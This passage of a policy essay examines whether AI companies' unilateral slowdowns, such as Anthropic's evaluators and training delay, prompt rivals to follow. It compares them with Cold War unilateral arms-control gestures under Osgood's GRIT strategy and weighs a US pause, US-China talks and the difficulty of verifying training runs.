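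| Training delay, announced November 30, 2026 | OpenAI called for common limits | No new delay in response; OpenAI's pauses had come earlier |

Amodei's commitment on evaluators is the best evidence that going first can work. Altman made the same commitment within hours and referred directly to Amodei's proposal. But OpenAI was already moving that way. In the weeks before the essay, it had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would break antitrust law, and its policy chief said it had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the companies had discussed evaluators in private, Amodei may only have been the first to announce them.

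OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain by its own accidents than by Anthropic's example. Both pauses followed security failures, and the August pause came before Amodei had asked anyone to slow down. If either company copied the other, Anthropic could as easily have copied OpenAI. Anthropic's delay also gave OpenAI little new reason to stop. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so rivals learned about Anthropic's standards but nothing new about the danger of their own models.

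Both companies were also under the same public pressure in September, as safety researchers had just resigned from each. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic, wrote that many of his colleagues felt trapped because if their companies stopped, less conscientious ones would take their place, and if they continued, they might contribute to enormous harm. This pressure could have led Altman to promise evaluators even if Amodei had said nothing, although probably not on the same day.

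Developers may also have been preparing for regulation. More lawmakers were calling for rules, and a law requiring evaluators and a waiting period would be less of a burden for a company that already had them than for its rivals. Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for suspicion. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei called for stronger federal powers and for leaving states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the company may ask for less in private than in public.

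A stock-market listing could strengthen or weaken a company's safety commitments, because a company about to sell shares wants to look responsible but also has to promise growth. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. According to Acessa's *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026), Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI on the day of Amodei's September essay, citing the work still to do on safety and cooperation. According to Yeni Şafak, however, OpenAI was waiting until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic.

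Google is a useful comparison because it has been a listed company for decades and the worst incidents of the summer were not its own. If Amodei's example were enough by itself, Google might have slowed down too. Instead it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the repost site Freedom Bunker. This is only weak evidence against Amodei, because companies train models well before they release them, so Google must have started most of this work before September. Anthropic also released new models in the same period. The start dates of Google's next training runs would be better evidence, but Google doesn't publish them.

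SpaceXAI and Meta signed the September accord, but signing it is not evidence of how fast a company trains its models. Musk agreed with Amodei but did not promise any specific measure. So far, only OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, has clearly matched one of Anthropic's unilateral promises in 2026.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a broader theory of how one company can influence the rest, which he calls the race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

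The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no names, dates or numbers, and his evidence comes only from people who accepted a job at Anthropic. thezvi points out that candidates may mention Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about safety.

The spread of scaling policies is the best long-run evidence for the theory. Anthropic published first, and other leading developers followed. However, governments were also pushing for such policies, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Imitation can also weaken standards. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival lacked them, and in 2026 Anthropic gave its competitors' speed as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

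Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale. The public knew little about Claude at the time, and the delay could hardly have set an example for competitors who hadn't heard of it.

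Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up everyone else. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet in his November essay Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If so, Anthropic has room to give up more of its lead than it has so far. thezvi is harsher, concluding that Anthropic pulls others into two races at once, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and that the best practices are still far from adequate.

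In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as committing it to act alone only on the evaluators, with the rest of its pacing plan dependent on the whole industry. He also finds that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. The training delay and the 14-day rule go further than the unilateral commitment he describes, but Anthropic can end either one at any time.

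A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to do more alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic is 50% likely to finish first, the overall chance of success is 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out. This supports staying in the race, but the same figures can justify delays. A delay that cut Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 50% to 45% would be worthwhile if the extra work raised the chance of its AI turning out well from 80% to just over 82%. The defense also depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and each rival may believe the same about itself.

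### Would they back a pause for everyone?

The blogger Scott Alexander has asked the people who run AI companies to say simply whether they would support a pause that bound everyone. thezvi passed the request on to Amodei in response to the November essay. When a chief executive says a pause would be useless because others would keep racing, the public can't tell from that statement alone whether the executive would support a pause in which nobody raced.

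Neither company's post of November 30 gives a direct answer. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country stopped. He hasn't said whether the other two alone would make him reject a universal pause, though thezvi presumes they would. The July statement that Amodei signed supports a slower pace under international coordination, which is much less than a pause.

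Altman's public position is similar. He said in September that slowing down did not mean stopping, and OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Its leaders would give up superintelligence only if the alternative were losing control of the future.

Amodei makes a comparable promise in a parenthesis, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it is stronger than the February policy, under which Anthropic might carry on without adequate safeguards because others were close behind. The two are compatible only if Anthropic can lack adequate safeguards for a particular model while still believing that AI can be built safely. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would convince him that it can't.

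A clear yes to Alexander's question would show that a chief executive would rather see all companies hold back than all of them race, which would make an agreement worth negotiating. It wouldn't show whether a public first move by a rival could persuade the company to hold back too, because a company that favors a binding pause might still race if its rivals stopped and it remained free to continue.

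## Restraint between states

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, concerns governments more than companies. No court can enforce a promise between the United States and China, and neither government has much reason to take the other's word. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear weapons. They solved parts of it, and several times one country restrained itself first.

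### Osgood's strategy

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile states to start disarming without trusting each other. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), and Macmillan's psychology textbook presents it as an alternative to war or surrender. One state announces a small conciliatory step, takes it on schedule and, as the conflict scholars Burgess and Burgess explain, invites the other to do something similar. If the other side responds, the steps get larger and may lead to a détente, according to Common Dreams (2022).

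Osgood wanted the first steps to be small enough that the state could still defend itself if its rival took advantage of them. The rival also had to be able to verify each step. He thought a state should keep making small gestures for a while even if the rival didn't respond, because a suspicious rival might take the first one for a trick. But it should take larger risks only after the rival had responded. GRIT therefore starts with small unilateral commitments and makes the larger ones conditional.

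The steps should also grow slowly. In the earlier example of promises renewed each month, a developer lost 5 by delaying and its rival gained 8, so each side gained a net 0.6 for every unit both gave up. Suppose two states exchange concessions at the same rate. If the steps double in size, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, each state has gained 9 after four rounds but loses 16 if the other cheats in the fifth. If each step is only 1 larger than the last, each state has gained 6 after four rounds and loses 5 if the other cheats in the fifth, which leaves it 1 ahead.

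### Four Cold War attempts

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States stopped first, but a single Soviet explosion would have released it from the promise. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty on July 25, 45 days after the speech.

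Each side could check this ban from a distance, because fallout from an atmospheric explosion drifts across borders. Underground tests were much harder to check because they were difficult to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only two or three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests, and both countries continued them.

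It is hard to say how much the speech itself achieved. Kennedy announced in it that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The Americans and British had proposed a similar partial ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought both superpowers close to nuclear war, which gave them a new reason to reach an agreement. Kennedy's promise also gave up little at first, since both countries had just finished large series of tests.

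President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, committing the United States to dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defense. The Soviet Union had been insisting that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but 16 months later it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

The convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the program, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon's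 announcement. The United States had in fact stopped, but the Soviet Union could not see that it had.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still made sense for the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union responded by signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, but then violated it.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, initially until the end of the year, and offered to continue the halt if the United States also stopped testing. He extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after more than 18 months.

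The Reagan administration opposed a halt, saying the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. Verification was another American objection, but in 1986 the Soviet government let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, place seismographs near its main test site. The United States still did not agree to a halt. The moratorium may have helped in other ways, since official talks on testing began in late 1987 and the following year each country measured an explosion at the other's test site.

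On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, but most of these measures would go ahead whether or not it agreed. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised.

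Both governments had strong reasons of their own to act. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, they worried that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of thousands of small nuclear weapons. The American short-range weapons in Germany had lost most of their purpose when the country reunified.

| First step | Condition | Answer | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy stops atmospheric tests, 1963 | Lasts only while others do not test | Treaty completed in 45 days | Almost everything, from a distance |
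| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | None | Soviet agreement to a treaty after 16 months, then secret violation | Very little |
| Gorbachev stops all tests, 1985 | Lasts only if the United States joins | No American halt | Larger explosions from a distance, and smaller ones with nearby seismographs |
| Bush cuts short-range weapons, 1991 | None for most measures | Similar Soviet cuts in eight days | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads |

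### Why some steps got an answer

Kennedy's offer and Gorbachev's moratorium took nearly the same form. Each leader halted nuclear tests first and promised to continue the halt only if the other side also stopped, so the wording of the condition can't explain why only Kennedy's offer led to a treaty.

A better explanation is that the governments receiving the offers wanted different things. By the summer of 1963, Khrushchev was ready to give up atmospheric tests if the Americans did, so the two countries were in something like an assurance game. The Reagan administration seems to have preferred testing on both sides to testing on neither. That preference makes the game deadlock, in which no gesture can produce cooperation. In 1991, each government probably had reason to withdraw many of its weapons whatever the other did, as in the game called harmony. Soviet leaders in 1972 apparently wanted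 a treaty to bind the United States while they secretly kept their own program, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Gorbachev's second attempt supports this explanation. His answer to Bush in October 1991 included another moratorium on nuclear tests, and a year later Congress imposed an American one. The offer had barely changed since 1985, but the Cold War had ended and fewer Americans thought new warheads were necessary.

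Verification had less effect on whether the other side reciprocated than on whether states kept their promises. The United States kept testing during the Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985, although it could detect most Soviet tests, and Gorbachev reciprocated Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts although neither side could count the other's warheads. But both superpowers kept their promise to stop atmospheric tests, which were easy to detect, while the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, under which cheating was easy to hide.

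Four cases can't show how often gestures work, especially since people tend to remember the ones that did. *Just GRIT and Bear It*, which recommends the strategy for nuclear talks between the United States and Russia, cites Kennedy and Bush as its models. If rivals had answered 10 of 40 conciliatory gestures, and historians remembered 80% of the answered gestures and 20% of the others, they would remember eight successes and six failures. The success rate would look like 57% instead of 25%. President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in 1977 is one of the less famous failures. His defense secretary, Harold Brown, complained two years later that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut.

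Leaders also choose when to make a gesture. If they wait until they have reason to expect a good response, as Kennedy had after the Soviet Union agreed to talks, the record of past gestures will overstate the chance that one made when relations are bad will succeed.

### The case for an American pause

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to make a much larger first move than any of these. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, a detailed scenario of AI development going well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Semafor reports that the plan includes a temporary joint pause in frontier research.

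In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the AI Futures Project on December 1, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China to agree, partly to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China". He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens. Even then, he argues, it should go as slowly as it can without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

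Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of safety research, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't provide enough time. If the research took five years and the lead were six months, using up the whole lead would provide only a tenth of the time needed. He therefore thinks a six-month pause is worthwhile mainly if it leads to a deal.

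Measures that companies have taken alone look very small by this standard. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait before using a new model for research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

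Osgood's advice is hard to apply to AI. The United States would lose little by giving up two or three days of progress, even if China did not reciprocate, but China would hardly notice, and it could not tell from outside that Anthropic had delayed anything. A full national pause would be much easier to notice, but it is not the small step that Osgood advised.

How long the United States could wait for an answer without losing its lead depends on China's speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research. If all American progress stopped and China continued at its present speed,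 China would catch up in about six and a half months. If it could move only half as fast without new American models to follow, it would need 13 months. Both periods are shorter than the more than 18 months that Gorbachev waited for an American answer, which never came.

ChinaTalk expects milder measures to reduce the American lead over China by less than many people think. Suppose China gains about six months of progress by following the leaders. If American developers delayed each new model's release by an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This argument supports a slowdown better than a full pause,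 during which China could keep catching up by learning from existing models.

Suppose a deal with China is worth 100 to the United States and is 5% likely without a pause. If the loss from a failed pause is 10, pausing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a deal to at least about 14%. If the loss is 50, because the country has given up most of its lead, the chance must rise to about 37%. A short pause with a fixed end date is therefore a much better choice than an open-ended one, unless China needs a long pause to be convinced.

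The end date also matters because China would gain from drawing out the talks while American developers paused. If negotiators reported slow progress every month, the United States would have no clear moment to resume development. Gorbachev's repeated extensions show how easily a deadline can lose its force.

### Objections to pausing first

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he does want some coordination with China. DT Next describes the four levels of agreement that he has outlined, from the easiest to the hardest:

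- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body
- a speed limit on models that can improve themselves
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or a full pause.

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. He argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Like Osgood, he would begin with modest measures, but he would have the two governments agree on each one, whereas Osgood would have one government start alone. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips throughout.

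The two positions differ mostly over how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Lifland takes him to believe that a domestic slowdown could make it very small. If a slowdown could do that, a deal with China adds less, and the lead is worth protecting because it provides the extra time. If safety takes many years, the lead will run out anyway, and it may be better to give up some of it to get a deal.

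thezvi considers the worry about China manageable. He reads Amodei's objection as being about an American pause that China does not join, and thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows, particularly because China would find it hard to push the frontier forward by itself. On that view the United States could pause for a while and see what China did.

China may have little interest in even a sincere American offer if the deal would keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to pace AI on terms that keep it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China. Osgood would have expected threats to make a rival more suspicious. A pause that let China catch up would remove China's objection without a threat, but it would give up the lead that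 Amodei wants to preserve.

For now the American government opposes any such step. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation or anything else that could control or restrain "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI, and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He accepted that the technology has some bad elements that call for care. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued the next day that keeping the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A company can still slow down by itself, but Chinese officials who hear these statements have little reason to treat that as a signal from Washington.

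### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits.

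The Chinese State Council confirmed both a day later but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American wording and that all parties could discuss the technology in depth and seek consensus.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the agenda on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said they had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing,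 but when a journalist asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

The most specific result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Such an agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Each government would find it hard to check whether the other was complying, because software that recommends a target can look the same as software that chooses one.

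Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese statements support dialogue, warnings about incidents and human control, but they do not offer to slow Chinese development if the United States slows its own. Without such an offer, outsiders can only guess how China would respond to a pause, because a government could make these statements whether it wanted joint restraint or meant to race.

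The incident channel resembles the Washington-Moscow hotline, which the superpowers agreed to in June 1963, ten days after Kennedy's speech. A modest shared step like this could build some trust. But as of November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

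Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Congress has not yet passed a national reporting requirement, a step the United States could take without China's consent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

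On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. There may be good security reasons for these limits, and they lengthen the lead that the United States could use for a pause. But they make it easier for Chinese officials to see American talk of safety as an attempt to hold China back.

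Private companies' statements may meet the same suspicion. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's June proposal for a conditional pause and then turns to what it calls the company's "Early Construction of an AI Safety Narrative". This is an academic reading, not the Chinese government's, but the wording hints at the kind of doubt Soviet officials had about Nixon's announcement. The analysis also notes that the proposal would need both the United States and China to take part. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued before the September summit that important groups may not engage with pacing at all until one of the two governments calls it a priority, or at least a possibility. Such a statement would require far less sacrifice than a pause, but it would also be a much weaker signal.

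Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Warheads, explosions and training runs

An AI pause would be harder to verify than the nuclear test ban of 1963. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground and, if it takes place in the open air, leaves radioactive dust. A training run leaves no such trace. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are doing. The biological weapons ban had a similar problem, because laboratories could hide forbidden work inside permitted facilities.

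Arms control has generally worked best when inspectors could distinguish weapons from civilian goods. One argument for optimism is that inspectors could make the same distinction for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. The two may become separate if governments take over the most advanced work. At present, though, the companies closest to superintelligence sell versions of their best models to the public and use the same chips for research and for customers.

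Pausing AI would be harder for a state than ending nuclear tests, partly because AI has commercial value. Nuclear tests earn no revenue, and a government can end them by ordering its own laboratories to stop. A pause in AI would probably need a new law, and it would take income from some of the country's largest companies, which could lobby or sue to stop it. In the successful Cold War steps, states also gave up things they could largely do without. Kennedy could still test underground, Nixon still had nuclear weapons, and Bush was withdrawing weapons that had lost their purpose. A government that paused frontier AI would give up what it considers one of its most important advantages.

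An AI developer that paused could also restart quickly. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, with a long series of explosions that it had evidently prepared in advance. The United States took two weeks to resume underground tests and almost eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. A paused AI developer keeps its chips, staff and code, so it could probably restart a training run within days or weeks.

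This makes a pause less dangerous for the country that goes first, provided it finds out in time that its rival is racing. A few months of secret nuclear tests would not have deprived the other superpower of its ability to retaliate. The same delay in detecting AI development might matter much more if AI is already speeding up AI research, because an early lead could then grow by itself.

The pause is also a weaker signal if the United States can restart quickly, since China would know that the United States could end it within a week. Canceling a data center or dismantling chips under observation would be harder to reverse and therefore more convincing, but it would leave the United States further behind if China did not respond.
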